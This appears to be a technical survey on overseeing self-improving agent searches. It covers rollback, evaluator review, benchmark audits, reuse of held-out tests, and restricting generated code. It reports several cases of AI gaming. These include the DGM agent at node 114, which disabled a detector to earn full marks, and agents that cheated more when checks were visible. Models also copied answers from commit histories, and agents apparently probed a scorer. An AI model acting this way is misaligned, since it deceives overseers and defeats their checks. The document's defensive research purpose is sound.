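In the closest measurement, Sah and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, 600 tasks that involved modifying a simulated agent. For each task, the model also had to say what to record beforehand and how to undo the modification. The researchers then checked whether the undo worked from dozens of different starting states.

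Of the 600 modifications, 478 did what the task asked, but 197 of those (41%) failed the undo test. All 96 successful changes to simple settings passed. Changes to middleware, a chain of filters that handle each request in a fixed order, were the hardest to undo, and only one of the 76 successful ones passed.

The 41% figure reflects the undo commands as much as the model. For each of the 197 failures, the researchers used a fixed procedure with full information to try to build a working undo. It succeeded in 48 cases with the original commands and in 191 with a larger set, which included a command for restoring an ordered list. Given the larger set and several attempts, the model repaired 180. So most of these changes were reversible, but only if the system's designers had provided the necessary commands beforehand.

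Another of their experiments is closer to the archive problem. In each of 300 new tasks, the agent made one change and then a second, legitimate change, and the system had to undo the first without losing the second. The table shows how often each of three methods succeeded.

| Method | Second change in a different part of the agent | Second change in the same part |
|---|---|---|
| Restore a copy of everything | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
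| Restore a copy of only what the first change touched | 300 of 300 | 159 of 300 |
| Run an undo program written by the model | 243 of 300 | 131 of 300 |

Restoring everything was bound to fail because it also erases later changes. Restoring a more selective copy worked perfectly unless both changes affected the same part. For example, suppose the agent has two filters, a faulty change adds a third, and a later, legitimate change adds a fourth. Restoring the saved list of two filters removes both the third and the fourth.

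The model's undo programs never succeeded where the selective copy failed. So if a system can save the old values, it should do so rather than rely on a model to write an undo program. Sah and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that undo programs may be more useful where direct restoration isn't possible, but they haven't shown it.

Agents in an archive can depend on one another's code in the same way. If F's new search tool calls a function that D introduced, removing D's changes from F breaks the tool. The program will usually crash at that call, and the engineer can see from the crash what is missing. But a skill that refers to a deleted skill may not produce any error, because the agent can improvise.

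An old version may also no longer work with the current software. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026) points out that a skill written for a software project is valid for a particular release, and that an outdated skill may leave no error log. Restoring an old skill to fix a known fault could therefore introduce another that goes unnoticed.

An operator can find out what a rollback would do by testing it before relying on it. *EASE* (2026) runs the same tasks with a skill library as it stands and again with one edit reversed, then compares the results to measure how much the edit contributes. An operator could use the same comparison to see how much worse the results would be after a rollback. *Agentic Artifact Creation* (2026) recommends that a system record where each change it keeps came from, what it affects and how to reverse it, and that it run the change in a separate trial system before the change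 goes live.

### What a rollback can't reach

Restoring a file doesn't undo what the agent has already done elsewhere. If a customer-service agent learned from its memory to grant unreasonable refunds, deleting the memory stops the refunds but doesn't recover the money. It also doesn't recall emails the agent has sent or restore records it has overwritten in another company's database.

A system can at least watch for changes that a modification doesn't declare. Sah and colleagues compared the agent's state before and after each modification and logged its operations. This caught all 300 undeclared effects they had planted, with no false alarms in 300 controls. But their simulation doesn't include outside services or unmanaged processes. They write that irreversible effects require compensation, meaning further action to make up for the damage.

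The search may also reintroduce the fault. In the EvoTrace runs, about 30% of the lines added restored ones deleted earlier. The search had deleted those lines itself, unlike a fault removed by a person, but their return suggests that a model often goes back to the same ideas. If the evaluator hasn't changed, it will reward the fault as it did before.

It is better to turn the fault into a permanent test. Blocking the exact lines won't be enough, because the model almost never wrote the same program twice when Pelleriti and colleagues re-ran saved prompts. In the example above, the test would reject any agent whose log lacks the required entries, regardless of how the agent came to omit them.

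### How people maintain skills in practice

These procedures assume that someone maintains the stored versions. *From Registry to Repository* (Gao, Baltes and colleagues, 2026) studies how people maintain skills for coding agents. It covers 18,463 skills from a public registry and 23,199 from 5,876 software projects on GitHub, and matches copies to their originals. The skills didn't necessarily come from an automated search, but they are the same kind of artifact.

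Projects had copied 2,462 software-engineering skills from the registry, three quarters of them almost word for word. The projects made no later changes to 1,295 (53%) of the copies. For 40.2% of these, the original had since been updated at least once, so about 520 copies had missed a revision. If a revision removed a fault, any copy that missed it still has the fault. As with restoring B in the archive example, fixing the original doesn't change the versions already in use elsewhere.

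Gao and colleagues also read and classified the changes to 444 skills. In the 256 with no known original in the registry, additions outnumbered removals by 6.1 to 1, so these skills tend to get longer. People revised the instructions for handling failures in only 5.9% of copied skills and 7.1% of the others. The only content they often deleted was licence and authorship information in copied skills, which would help somebody trace a copy to its source.

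How often people roll back a skill is unknown. For skills without a known original, Gao and colleagues compared only the first and last versions, so their comparison would miss any change that someone later reversed.

#### Learning from old versions

Version histories can also help improve skills. In *VCE-Skill*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) collected successive versions of public skills and had a language model work out what each change did and why. The model then condensed the results into general advice, which the researchers gave to three existing methods for evolving skills. With four models, the advice raised the methods' average scores on five benchmarks by 3.20 to 4.98 points.

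Supplying the raw change records without the interpretation lowered scores below those of SkillOpt, the method the researchers were trying to improve, on all four models. The details of the edits were apparently more distracting than helpful. An engineer who inherits unexplained diffs might have similar trouble, although the study tested models, not people.

In Chen and colleagues' method, each proposed edit has a tag showing whether it came from the public histories or from the agent's own experience. They use these tags for something else, but the tags could also help with rollback. If a piece of public advice proved harmful, an engineer could use them to look for the edits based on it. The search would be incomplete, because the method can't always match a proposed edit to a change in the finished skill.

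### Compared with restoring a model

Engineers can also roll back a trained model by restoring a checkpoint, a saved copy of its weights. A company that holds its own weights can run the old model whenever it likes. Restoring an old prompt for a hosted model is less reliable in this respect, because the provider may no longer offer the model the prompt was written for.

But a checkpoint can only restore everything at once, like the full copy in Sah and colleagues' experiment. If harmful training data entered in March and the team finds it in June, restoring the March checkpoint also discards whatever the model learned in between. To keep the rest, the team has to repeat the training without the bad data or try to correct the weights directly.

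*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) found that simple repairs to skills stored in a model's weights made the skills work better in combination but largely erased the skill being repaired. It also recommends that developers who replace a skill retest the skills trained alongside it. According to the paper, these results suggest tests for libraries of text or code skills but don't establish how such libraries behave.

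The advantage of text over a checkpoint is that an engineer can often remove one instruction and keep the rest. But when later edits had changed the same part of the simulated agent, even the best method for removing an instruction failed in 141 of 300 cases.

Some systems lose the advantage of easy rollback by training a model on outputs produced with their text artifacts. The image-generation system described earlier records what its generator produces using the skill library, then trains the generator on those records. If a skill later proves faulty, deleting its text won't remove what the generator learned from it. The operator also needs a checkpoint from before that training, and the version labels on the recorded outputs to identify the right one.

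## Checking the evaluator instead of each candidate

When an operator turns a known fault into a permanent test, the test applies to every candidate the search produces from then on. Rejecting one faulty candidate has no such effect on the others. This difference is the basis of an argument for spending review time on the evaluation harness, meaning the tasks, graders, measuring code, sandbox and selection rule that together decide what a search keeps. (Some papers use "harness" for an agent's scaffold instead.)

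### The argument and its premises

The argument runs as follows:

1. A search has one evaluation harness and may have thousands of candidates.
2. Selection acts only through the harness, so a trait that doesn't affect what the harness measures can't help a candidate survive.
3. An hour spent on the harness therefore affects more of what the search keeps than an hour spent on a candidate.

The premise that there are far fewer evaluators than candidates holds well for the EvoTrace runs, where 16 tasks, each with its own evaluator, produced 10,672 programs. It is weaker for the DGM, whose main evaluator was SWE-bench Verified. Every task in that benchmark has its own tests, so reviewing the harness means reviewing hundreds of test suites. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems before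 the company chose the benchmark's 500. That makes more than 5,000 reviews, while the DGM's run produced 80 agents. Reading all 80 would have been less work for someone who wanted to oversee only that run. The reviews were worthwhile because many teams use the benchmark.

The harness may also change. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future versions of the DGM could modify their own rule for picking parents, or evolve the tasks along with the agents. A reviewer would then have to check the harness again after each change.

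Selection does influence candidates, but so do the tendencies and errors of the model that writes the code. The double-free bug in one of the cache heuristics didn't affect the score because the evaluator never ran the code that contained it. Dwivedula and colleagues conclude that compiling and testing generated code isn't enough to make it safe, and they cite another project whose generated heuristics had similar memory errors. More work on the existing tests would have exposed the bug only if somebody had thought to run the other deletion method.

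The value of an hour spent checking the harness depends on the chance of finding a gap. In the earlier example of 1,000 candidates with 10 cheats, suppose all 10 use the same trick. At 15 minutes each, a person can read four random candidates in an hour and will come across 0.04 cheats on average. An hour on the harness could stop all 10, so it is the better choice if it has more than a 0.4% chance of closing the gap. But if the person reads from the top group, where a third of the candidates cheat, they will come across 1.3 on average. The hour on the harness then needs a 13% chance of success to be as useful, which is a lot to expect from someone who doesn't yet know the trick.

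The main weakness of this argument is that someone has to think of an unwanted behaviour before writing a check for it, and nobody can list all of them in advance. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out properties such as safety and robustness, self-improvement could amplify misalignment from one generation to the next. They propose including such properties in the score. But when they scored agents on invented tool calls, the agent at node 114 earned full marks by disabling the detector. Adding a check to the score also gives the search a new way to gain points without improving the behaviour being checked.

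Mistakes in the harness can affect as many candidates as improvements do. A faulty grader can misjudge every candidate in the search, so it can do more damage than a reader who makes one wrong decision about one candidate.

### The parts of a harness

A reviewer can check each part of a harness separately. The operator checks the result with a held-out test, a set of tasks that the search never uses.

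| Part | What a reviewer checks | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Whether the description contains everything a solution needs | The task is impossible, or its answer is already public |
| Grader | Whether it accepts all correct solutions and rejects incomplete ones | It insists on a particular function name, or barely tests the new feature |
| Measuring code | Whether its readings come from something the candidate can't alter | It relies on what the candidate reports about itself |
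| Access | What a candidate can read and write | The candidate copies an answer or changes a counter |
| Selection rule | Whether it compares scores fairly and allows for luck | It keeps a lucky candidate or drops a good one |
| Held-out test | Who has seen its results, and how often | The search gradually adapts to it |

A reviewer can check the measuring code by tracing each number that affects the score to its source. The cache simulator, for example, took each heuristic's memory use from the heuristic's own declaration. The DGM's detector had a similar weakness. Zhang and colleagues hid the detector from the agents, but the markers it searched for came from `coding_agent.py`, a file that every agent could edit. A reviewer could have noticed this before the search began, without reading any candidates. A safer design would have the sandbox record each tool call, because the agent can't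 edit the sandbox.

The selection rule is usually short, but its effects aren't obvious from its text. The DGM, for example, runs the full evaluation only on agents that score over 40% on 60 tasks. An agent with a true success rate of 45% will fail to qualify about a quarter of the time by chance, and one with a true rate of 35% will qualify about 17% of the time. An engineer can calculate these error rates before the search starts and decide whether to use more tasks.

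A reviewer can also test a harness by submitting bad candidates on purpose. A kernel that does nothing should fail, and so should a cache heuristic that declares zero bytes of memory. If either scores well, the reviewer has found a gap in the harness without waiting for the search to exploit it.

### Two audits of coding benchmarks

Anyone could read the tasks and graders of SWE-bench Verified. For each problem, the model receives a resolved issue and the code from before the fix. Its solution has to pass two sets of tests. The first set fails on the old code and passes if the issue is fixed. The second set passes both before and after the fix, and checks that nothing else broke. The model doesn't see any tests.

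In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems, 27.6% of the benchmark, that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers examined each problem, and another team verified any flaw they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems:

- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow. They required details of implementation that the description didn't mention, so they rejected many correct solutions.
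- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide. They checked for extra functions that the description hadn't asked for.
- Another 5.1% had other flaws.

One narrow test imports `get_annotation`, a function the original developers created. The issue never mentions that name, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. One set of wide tests, for a mathematical function in the library SymPy, covers three separate issues that the developers' change fixed, but the description includes only one. Models often fixed that issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

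The percentages correspond to 82 flawed problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark. The true share may be higher, because the audit left out 362 problems. Zhang and colleagues had chosen the benchmark partly because they believed all its tasks were solvable, and they wanted to avoid using computing time on impossible ones.

The flaws probably don't explain the DGM's improvement from 20% to 50%, since the starting agent and the best one faced the same kind of tasks. But they may have influenced which agents the search selected. A narrow test gives credit to an agent that happens to choose the developers' function name, and an agent that makes several attempts has more chances to choose it.

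The name may also have been in a model's training data. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't ask for. In its reasoning, the model wrote that the parameter might have been added around version 4.1 of Django, the web framework the task used. OpenAI also used GPT-5 to question three models about the benchmark, and all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks.

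#### Strict tests and lenient tests

A grader that is too strict rejects good work, which wastes effort and distorts the comparison between candidates. Leniency is worse for an overseer, because the search keeps code that doesn't work. OpenAI's audit was better suited to finding overly strict graders, because it started from problems that o3 often failed, and a model is unlikely to keep failing a test that checks very little.

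OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. The next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen SWE-bench Pro problems. The most common fault was that tests were too lenient, and many barely checked the required function.

OpenAI later audited the new benchmark as well. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Two groups then reviewed the flagged tasks. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, found 200 broken tasks, and human engineers, five to a task, found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and has withdrawn its recommendation of it.

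The two groups differed most over lenient tests. The engineers chose these as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in only 4.1%. If that pattern holds elsewhere, a team that relies on models to check its graders will tend to miss lenient tests, the fault that matters most for oversight.

The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. At 80.3%, a model passes 587 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so at least 56 of the passes must come from broken tasks. Using the engineers' count of broken tasks, it's at least 105. Some of those solutions may be correct, since a lenient test can also pass correct work. But the score doesn't distinguish them from incomplete fixes, recalled answers and lucky guesses.

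These audits show that evaluators, like candidates, can be flawed even when people can read them. Three experts had read every problem in SWE-bench Verified, yet dozens of serious flaws remained. The evaluator for a single search probably gets much less attention, but it may also be simpler, because timing a kernel or checking whether circles overlap requires fewer judgments than grading a bug fix.

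### What candidates can read and write

Candidates need some access to their environment to work, and a reviewer has to find out what else that access allows. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories instead of solving the tasks. Commit histories are useful for oversight and rollback, but these also contained the answers.

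The problem with the cache simulator's counters arose because the simulator didn't enforce the rule that heuristics could only read them. A reviewer of the harness could look for every rule of this kind and try to break it.

The DGM paper is less clear about what the agents could edit. The main text excludes parent selection and archive maintenance from self-modification. But the ethics statement describes the scope of self-improvement as "the agent's own Python codebase and evaluation harnesses", which could mean that agents were able to edit the evaluation code too. In their safety discussion, Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring an unmodifiable part of the system that could evaluate and halt the rest.

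#### Hidden and visible checks

The DGM's agents cheated more often when they could see the checking functions, which is the most direct evidence that hiding a check helps. But Zhang and colleagues give no rates and don't describe the comparison, so readers can't tell how much cheating hiding the functions prevented.

Hiding the detector didn't prevent what happened at node 114. That agent's parent couldn't see the detector, but it could see the markers, and the instruction not to change them suggested that they mattered. Hiding a check also doesn't prevent accidents, such as an agent disabling a detector while tidying its code.

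Correct solutions can fail when tests are hidden. With the narrow tests in SWE-bench Verified, a model that solved the problem couldn't know it also had to use a particular name. It is better to tell candidates every requirement and hide only the code that checks it. For the tool-call experiment, that would mean telling the agent to report only the tools it had really used, while a detector it couldn't access compared its claims with the sandbox's record.

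The people who review the harness still need to see everything. This makes outside review difficult, because models may learn published tests in training. OpenAI recommends protecting benchmark data with passwords for this reason. An operator could give outside reviewers private access instead of publishing the tests.

Capable agents may also try to find out what is hidden. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 seemed to do so mainly to learn how their automated scorer worked.

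### What a held-out test guarantees

A held-out test can show whether a score carries over to new tasks of the same kind. The test's margin of error depends on the number of tasks, the number of candidates, and whether the candidates were fixed before the test.

Suppose one candidate has a true success rate $p$ and scores $\hat p$ on $n$ independently drawn tasks. A standard result in probability, Hoeffding's inequality, limits the chance of a large error:

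$$P(|\hat p - p| \ge \tau) \le 2e^{-2\tau^2 n}$$

If $k$ candidates take the same test, the chance that at least one score is off by $\tau$ or more can't exceed the sum of their separate chances, $2k\,e^{-2\tau^2 n}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$, the risk the operator will accept, and solving for $\tau$ gives

$$\tau = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, all $k$ scores are within $\tau$ of their true values. The table shows the bound in percentage points for $\delta = 0.05$.

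| Candidates | 500 tasks | 2,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 10.3 | 5.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.2 | 6.6 |

On 500 tasks, testing 1,000 candidates instead of one widens the error bound on each score by only about 4 percentage points. The bound covers all the candidates at once, so it already allows for the best score being partly luck. It is a worst-case limit, so most errors will be much smaller.

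#### Why repeated use weakens it

The formula requires the candidates to be fixed before anyone sees a result. In agent search, each score influences which candidates come next.

An artificial example shows how much this matters. Suppose a search has no information about the subject of a test with 500 yes-or-no questions, and submits 1,000 sheets of random answers. By luck, about 480 sheets score above 50%, on average by less than 2 percentage points. The search keeps those sheets and combines them by majority vote. Each kept sheet is right slightly more often than it is wrong, and voting adds up these small advantages. The combined sheet therefore gets about 79% of the questions right, although it would get 50% on new questions.

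The error is 29 points, although the bound for 1,000 candidates was about 10. The bound covered the random sheets, which didn't depend on the test, but not the combined sheet, which the search built from the test's results. A search that merges its high-scoring programs does something similar, but with less freedom, because a working program can't simply give an arbitrary answer to each question.

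Statisticians have known about this problem for decades. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1983 simulation by David Freedman. He selected the variables that looked significant in a dataset, then fitted a model with those variables to the same data. The results showed significant relationships even when none existed.

#### The reusable holdout

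Dwork and colleagues designed a way to use a held-out test, or holdout, many times. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, stands between the holdout and whoever is developing the candidates. Applied to agent search, it would work like this:

1. The operator sets a threshold, such as 1 percentage point, and a budget for the number of times the search may overfit.
2. For each candidate, the algorithm calculates the average score on the search tasks and on the holdout.
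3. If the two averages differ by less than the threshold, the algorithm returns the score on the search tasks. The search learns only that the holdout roughly agrees.
4. If they differ by more, the algorithm returns the holdout score with a little random noise added, and reduces the budget by one.
5. When the budget reaches zero, the algorithm stops answering.

The algorithm also adds noise to the threshold, so a search can't learn much by submitting candidates close to the limit. The technique comes from differential privacy, a way of publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about any member. Here the members are the test tasks, and if no single task has much influence on the algorithm's answers, the search can't adapt to particular tasks.

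The number of candidates the method can handle grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number that overfit grows no faster than the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) treats this condition as a limitation and offers a related method for a wider range of hypotheses.

The guarantee is of limited use for agent benchmarks because it requires so many tasks. Suppose an operator wants to test 1,000 candidates, allow up to 10 cases of overfitting, and keep every answer within 10 points of the truth with 95% confidence. Dwork and colleagues' theorem then requires about 17 million holdout tasks, while SWE-bench Verified has 500. The theorem uses simple constants rather than the tightest possible ones, so the real requirement is lower, but the theorem as stated does not cover a test of 500 tasks.

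Their second method, SparseValidate, is closer to something an operator could use. It reports only whether each candidate passes a check, such as scoring at least 50% on the holdout, and it stops after a set number of failures. If it stops at the third failure, the results before any candidate's test include at most two failures. If we also treat the model's random choices as settled in advance, each possible sequence of earlier results leads to exactly one next candidate. A search of 1,000 candidates then has about 167 million possible candidates, all fixed before the test begins. With $k$ set to that number, the formula gives a bound of 15 points on 500 tasks.

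Exact scores reveal far more. A 500-task test has 501 possible scores, so ten reported scores allow $501^{10}$ different histories, and the bound for the eleventh candidate is 26 points. An operator with a small held-out test should therefore report as little as possible and count how many times anyone has consulted the test.

#### What happens in practice

Overfitting in practice can be much milder than the worst case. Machine learning competitions are a natural test. As Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) points out, teams can repeatedly submit models and see how they do on a fixed holdout. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* examined over one hundred Kaggle competitions, comparing the public rankings, which competitors could see throughout, with final rankings based on a separate test used only once. It found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

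That is reassuring about ordinary reuse, but people wrote those submissions, and they could reject an idea if they saw no good reason for it to improve the ranking. An agent search may have only the score to guide it. When Pelleriti and colleagues re-scored searches on private tests, they found that some had overfitted the public tests within 100 iterations.

The bound also doesn't help against objective hacking if the held-out tasks use the same measuring code as the search, because the bound can hold while a cheat keeps scoring well on new tasks. To detect the cheat, the operator has to measure the held-out tasks differently, for example by having engineers read a few of the solutions.

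### Closing gaps that readers find

Reviewing candidates and the harness together works better than reviewing either alone, because a fault in a high-scoring candidate is also evidence of a gap in the harness. In 2024, engineers read the problems in SWE-bench Verified one by one and missed many flaws. OpenAI's later audit used o3's repeated failures to decide where to look, and its filter for SWE-bench Pro examined models' attempts along with the tests.

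The top group of 15 candidates in the earlier example contained 5 of the 10 cheats. If all the cheats use the same trick, the reader needs to notice it only once. A reader who detects a cheat 59% of the time has about a 99% chance of catching at least one of the five, provided that missing one doesn't make the next miss more likely. The operator can then write a check for the trick, run it on the whole archive to find the other cheats, including the five that nobody has read, and keep using it on later candidates.

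The operator can also use the archive to test the check itself. A new check for invented tool calls should reject node 114, which Zhang and colleagues know to be a cheat, and accept node 96, which they judged honest. If it rejects node 96, it is probably too strict, like the test that required `get_annotation`, and the operator can correct it before it affects the search.

A better harness also helps reviewers. If the cache simulator measured each heuristic's memory use, reviewers wouldn't need to add up the sizes of the heuristic's fields. They could spend that time on code the tests never run, which is where the double-free bug was.

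Reviewers have to keep reading candidates after each repair to the evaluator, because the search will favour any trick that still works. A reviewer who looks only for the old trick will find nothing and may conclude that no cheating remains. Reading the candidates whose scores held up best under the new check is more useful, since any cheat among them relies on something the check doesn't cover.

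Some faults are too varied for this approach. A test that deletes objects by name would have caught the double-free bug in that heuristic, but it wouldn't catch a memory error in other code that runs only in rare conditions. An engineer can't write a test for every such condition, so it can be easier to prevent the search from writing code with these errors.

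## Limiting what the search may write

If a language has no instruction for freeing memory, no candidate program written in it can free the same memory twice, and nobody has to look for that bug. Dwivedula and colleagues built their system, Vulcan, around this idea. They consider manual review impractical, so they wanted automatic protection against crashes, memory errors and endless loops.

Tightening the limit keeps out more faults but can also exclude every solution worth finding. Before building Vulcan, the team tried a tight limit on cache heuristics. A simple rule, either FIFO or LRU, picked eight candidates for eviction, and the evolved function could choose only among them. LRU (least recently used) removes the object that has gone longest without a request. The table shows how much each approach reduced cache misses compared with plain FIFO, as a range over ten workloads.

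| What the model could write | Improvement over FIFO |
|---|---|
| The whole heuristic, after the team corrected faults by hand | 1.2% to 13.66% |
| The whole heuristic, using Claude Code | 0.2% to 23% |
| A choice among eight objects picked by LRU | 0.05% to 7.76% |
| A choice among eight objects picked by FIFO | 0.01% to 0.19% |
| Nothing (plain LRU) | 0.04% to 7.53% |

None of the restricted heuristics had a memory error. But fifty iterations of search on top of LRU raised its best result by only 0.23 percentage points. The gap between restricted and unrestricted search could be wider than in the table, because the paper's appendix reports an improvement of 36.4% to 46.8% for Claude Code.

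### How Vulcan divides the work

Vulcan's limit lies between these extremes. The faults in the unrestricted heuristics came from code that stored data or interacted with the simulator, not from the decision about what to evict. Vulcan therefore leaves the decision to the model and most of the rest to people:

1. A developer writes a template, which lists the measurements the heuristic can see and contains the code that acts on its answer. The developer also supplies the evaluator and a prompt.
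2. The template asks for one of two kinds of function. A VALUE function returns a single number, such as how much data a network connection may send before waiting for a reply. A RANK function gives each object a score, and trusted code then sorts the objects and acts on the list, for example by evicting the lowest.
3. The model chooses "listeners", prewritten components that keep statistics such as moving averages and percentiles. The function can query them but can't store anything itself.
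4. The model writes the function in Anvil, a small language based on C++. The compiler rejects anything outside Anvil's grammar and translates the rest into C.
5. The evaluator scores the result, and the search continues as usual.

One of the evolved RANK functions decides which pages (blocks of memory) a computer should move from slow memory to fast memory. It uses two moving averages of how often programs access a page. Let $f$ be the one that reacts quickly and $s$ the one that reacts slowly. Unless $s$ is almost zero, the score is

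$$f\times\bigl(1+0.55\,\min(f/s,\ 2.5)\bigr)$$

A page with steady use, where both averages are 100, scores 155. A page whose use is rising, with $f=80$ and $s=32$, scores 190 and gets priority, although its recent use is lower. The function is safe to run and easy to read.

### What the language rules out

Anvil has numbers, arithmetic, conditions, loops with a fixed limit, and common mathematical functions. Each thing it leaves out rules out a type of fault:

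| Missing from Anvil | Fault that no candidate can contain |
|---|---|
| Pointers and arrays | Accessing the wrong memory, or freeing it twice |
| Requests for new memory, and data that outlasts a call | Memory use that keeps growing |
| Recursion and unlimited loops | Running forever |

These guarantees hold for every input, including inputs nobody has tested. The function also can't change the simulator's counters, because it can only return a number.

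However, the guarantees hold only if the trusted code has the same properties. Vulcan's library and the Anvil compiler each have about 3,500 lines, in C++ and OCaml respectively. The team evolved heuristics for 32 combinations of cache and workload, and reports the length of two, which have 29 and 50 lines. If the others are similar, all 32 together have about 1,300 lines, so reading the winners would be less work than checking the library and the compiler. Checking the trusted code is worthwhile if many projects reuse it, and it also covers the losing candidates, which have to run during the search.

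The templates add little to this work. They are 62 to 104 lines long, and the same 74-line template was used for all 32 cache searches. Dwivedula and colleagues also expect the fixed format to make heuristics easier to review, because a reader already knows what the inputs and output will be, but they don't measure this.

A candidate can have all three properties and still be useless. The search for the page-moving function started from a version that scores every page 0, so no page ever moves. That version has no memory errors or leaks and always finishes.

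The properties also don't ensure that code is fast, fair or correct. A loop limited to a trillion steps ends, but too late to be useful. The evolved cache heuristics took on average 13.4 times as long to run as FIFO, and the team imposed a 100-second timeout to discourage slow ones. A RANK function for sharing a processor could put the same person's program last every time. A simplified cache heuristic in the paper divides by the time between an object's arrival and its latest request, which would be zero for an object requested only once. The full version may handle this case, but Anvil's three guarantees don't cover it.

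Memory use can also be large even when its growth is limited. Some listeners store many past values for each object, and the paper doesn't say whether the simulator counts that memory against the cache. If the simulator doesn't count it, the evolved heuristics have an advantage similar to the one the earlier heuristics got by under-reporting their memory.

People also still have to read the code to find out what it does. The same simplified heuristic adds a term called `ghost_bonus` to the score of a recently evicted object, and the cache keeps objects with higher scores. But the paper's text describes this term as a penalty.

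### What the limits cost in performance

Vulcan's clearest comparison with unrestricted search uses the problem of scheduling jobs on rented cloud computers. Providers rent out spare "spot" machines cheaply but can take them back at any time. A scheduler has to finish a job by a deadline, choosing at each step between a spot machine, a reliable but expensive one, and waiting. The team compared Vulcan with ADRS, an earlier approach in which the model can edit the whole scheduler, and ran both searches for 100 iterations.

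Compared with a simple greedy rule, Vulcan's scheduler saved an average of \$7.12 per job, the best ADRS scheduler saved \$4.31, and the best human-designed scheduler saved about \$1.45. Vulcan's restricted search may have done better because it used all its attempts to improve the decision rather than rewrite the surrounding code.

On a harder version of the task, where the scheduler can also move a job to another region, Vulcan saved about 7% less than the unrestricted search. This version doesn't fit either interface, so the team split it in two. A VALUE function decides whether to move, and then a RANK function picks the destination. The decision to move therefore can't depend on how good the possible destinations are. That could explain some of the 7% gap, although the paper doesn't test this. Both comparisons seem to use only one search per method, so chance may also have affected the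 results.

In the other two domains, restricted search is compared with human-designed rules, so the results show that it can be useful but not how much the restrictions reduce performance. Vulcan's heuristic beat all nine human-designed rules in two of the 32 cache cases and ranked in the top three in 13. On one Twitter workload it missed 35.4% of requests, while two well-known rules missed over 72%.

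A heuristic for moving pages between fast and slow memory, evolved on an emulator, outperformed the human-designed system ARMS by 14.2% on real hardware on the benchmark that had guided the search. It matched ARMS on the other workloads. Another heuristic, evolved for a graph-analysis program, did 4% worse than ARMS on that program. Dwivedula and colleagues suggest that scoring pages one at a time may not capture how the program uses memory. If so, no RANK function that scores pages this way would do well on it, however long the search ran.

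The team also removed the listeners, so that a function had access to only the latest measurements. In the simpler cloud task, the full system saved about 2.6 times as much as this version. In the cache tests, removing the listeners changed the results by only 0.84% on average. The cloud result suggests that developers can sometimes improve a restricted search by giving it better information, without letting it write more dangerous code.

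### Limits on files and on the search process

A simpler limit specifies which files a search can change. Lin and colleagues set such limits on a model that revised the skills and other files that guide an agent. On two of their three benchmarks, the model could edit only the skills directory. On the third, it could also edit the system prompt and add entries to the memory, but not change or delete existing entries. Tools and evaluation files were read-only on all three.

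Even with these limits, Qwen3-235B made a large gain on SWE-bench Verified through changes to skills alone. The limits also make review easier, because every change is in a known place. Since entries can only be added to memory, a reviewer can start reading where they last stopped. But the model can't remove a bad entry, so a person has to do it.

The system sends the model a list of its permissions at the start of each cycle. Because the list is only an instruction in a prompt, the model can disobey it, as the DGM's node 114 disobeyed an instruction to leave its markers alone. An operator has to enforce such rules in the file system to make them reliable.

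Even enforced permissions only limit where the model can write. Lin and colleagues warn that wrong lessons, unsafe rules for using tools, or private information could still enter the files and affect later tasks. They say their controls make the experiments auditable but don't guarantee safety elsewhere. A skill could also include an instruction for the working agent to change a file that the model revising the skill couldn't change itself. The operator therefore has to restrict both that model and the agent.

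Zhang and colleagues gave the DGM's agents more freedom by letting them rewrite any of their own code, but fixed the rule for choosing parents. An overseer can therefore calculate each agent's chance of becoming the next parent.

*Hyperagents* (2026) describes a variant in which agents can change the rule for choosing parents. The agent most recently added to the archive uses its own code to choose the next parents. In the published pseudocode, agents still cannot change the evaluation or the check for a valid agent. The modifiable rule came to favor promising agents, whereas choosing parents at random produced many weak ones. The handcrafted rule consistently produced strong agents, so there is little sign that keeping it fixed held the search back.

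Letting agents change the rule that selects parents makes oversight harder. A reviewer has to read the newest agent's selection code to know which agents might become parents, and that code can change whenever an agent is added. Quarantining a faulty agent also takes more work, because the operator has to stop it from becoming a parent and from choosing parents for others.

### Proving that evolved code meets a specification

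Anvil's guarantees are the same for every program. To prove that a particular program does its job, someone first has to state the job precisely. *AutoICE* (Luo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a search that writes C functions together with such statements. The statements are in ACSL, a formal notation for what must be true when a function is called and what will then be true when it returns.

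The tool Frama-C first checks that each candidate's code and ACSL are well formed. A plugin then turns them into logical claims, which automatic theorem provers try to prove. A candidate gets one point for each stage it passes, and the search stops when one scores 2. Unlike a test, the proof covers every input that the specification allows.

In one example, the request is for a function that finds the largest number in an array. The final specification makes these demands:

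- The caller must supply a readable array with at least one element.
- The result must be at least as large as every element.
- The result must equal one of the elements.
- The function must not change anything in the caller's memory.

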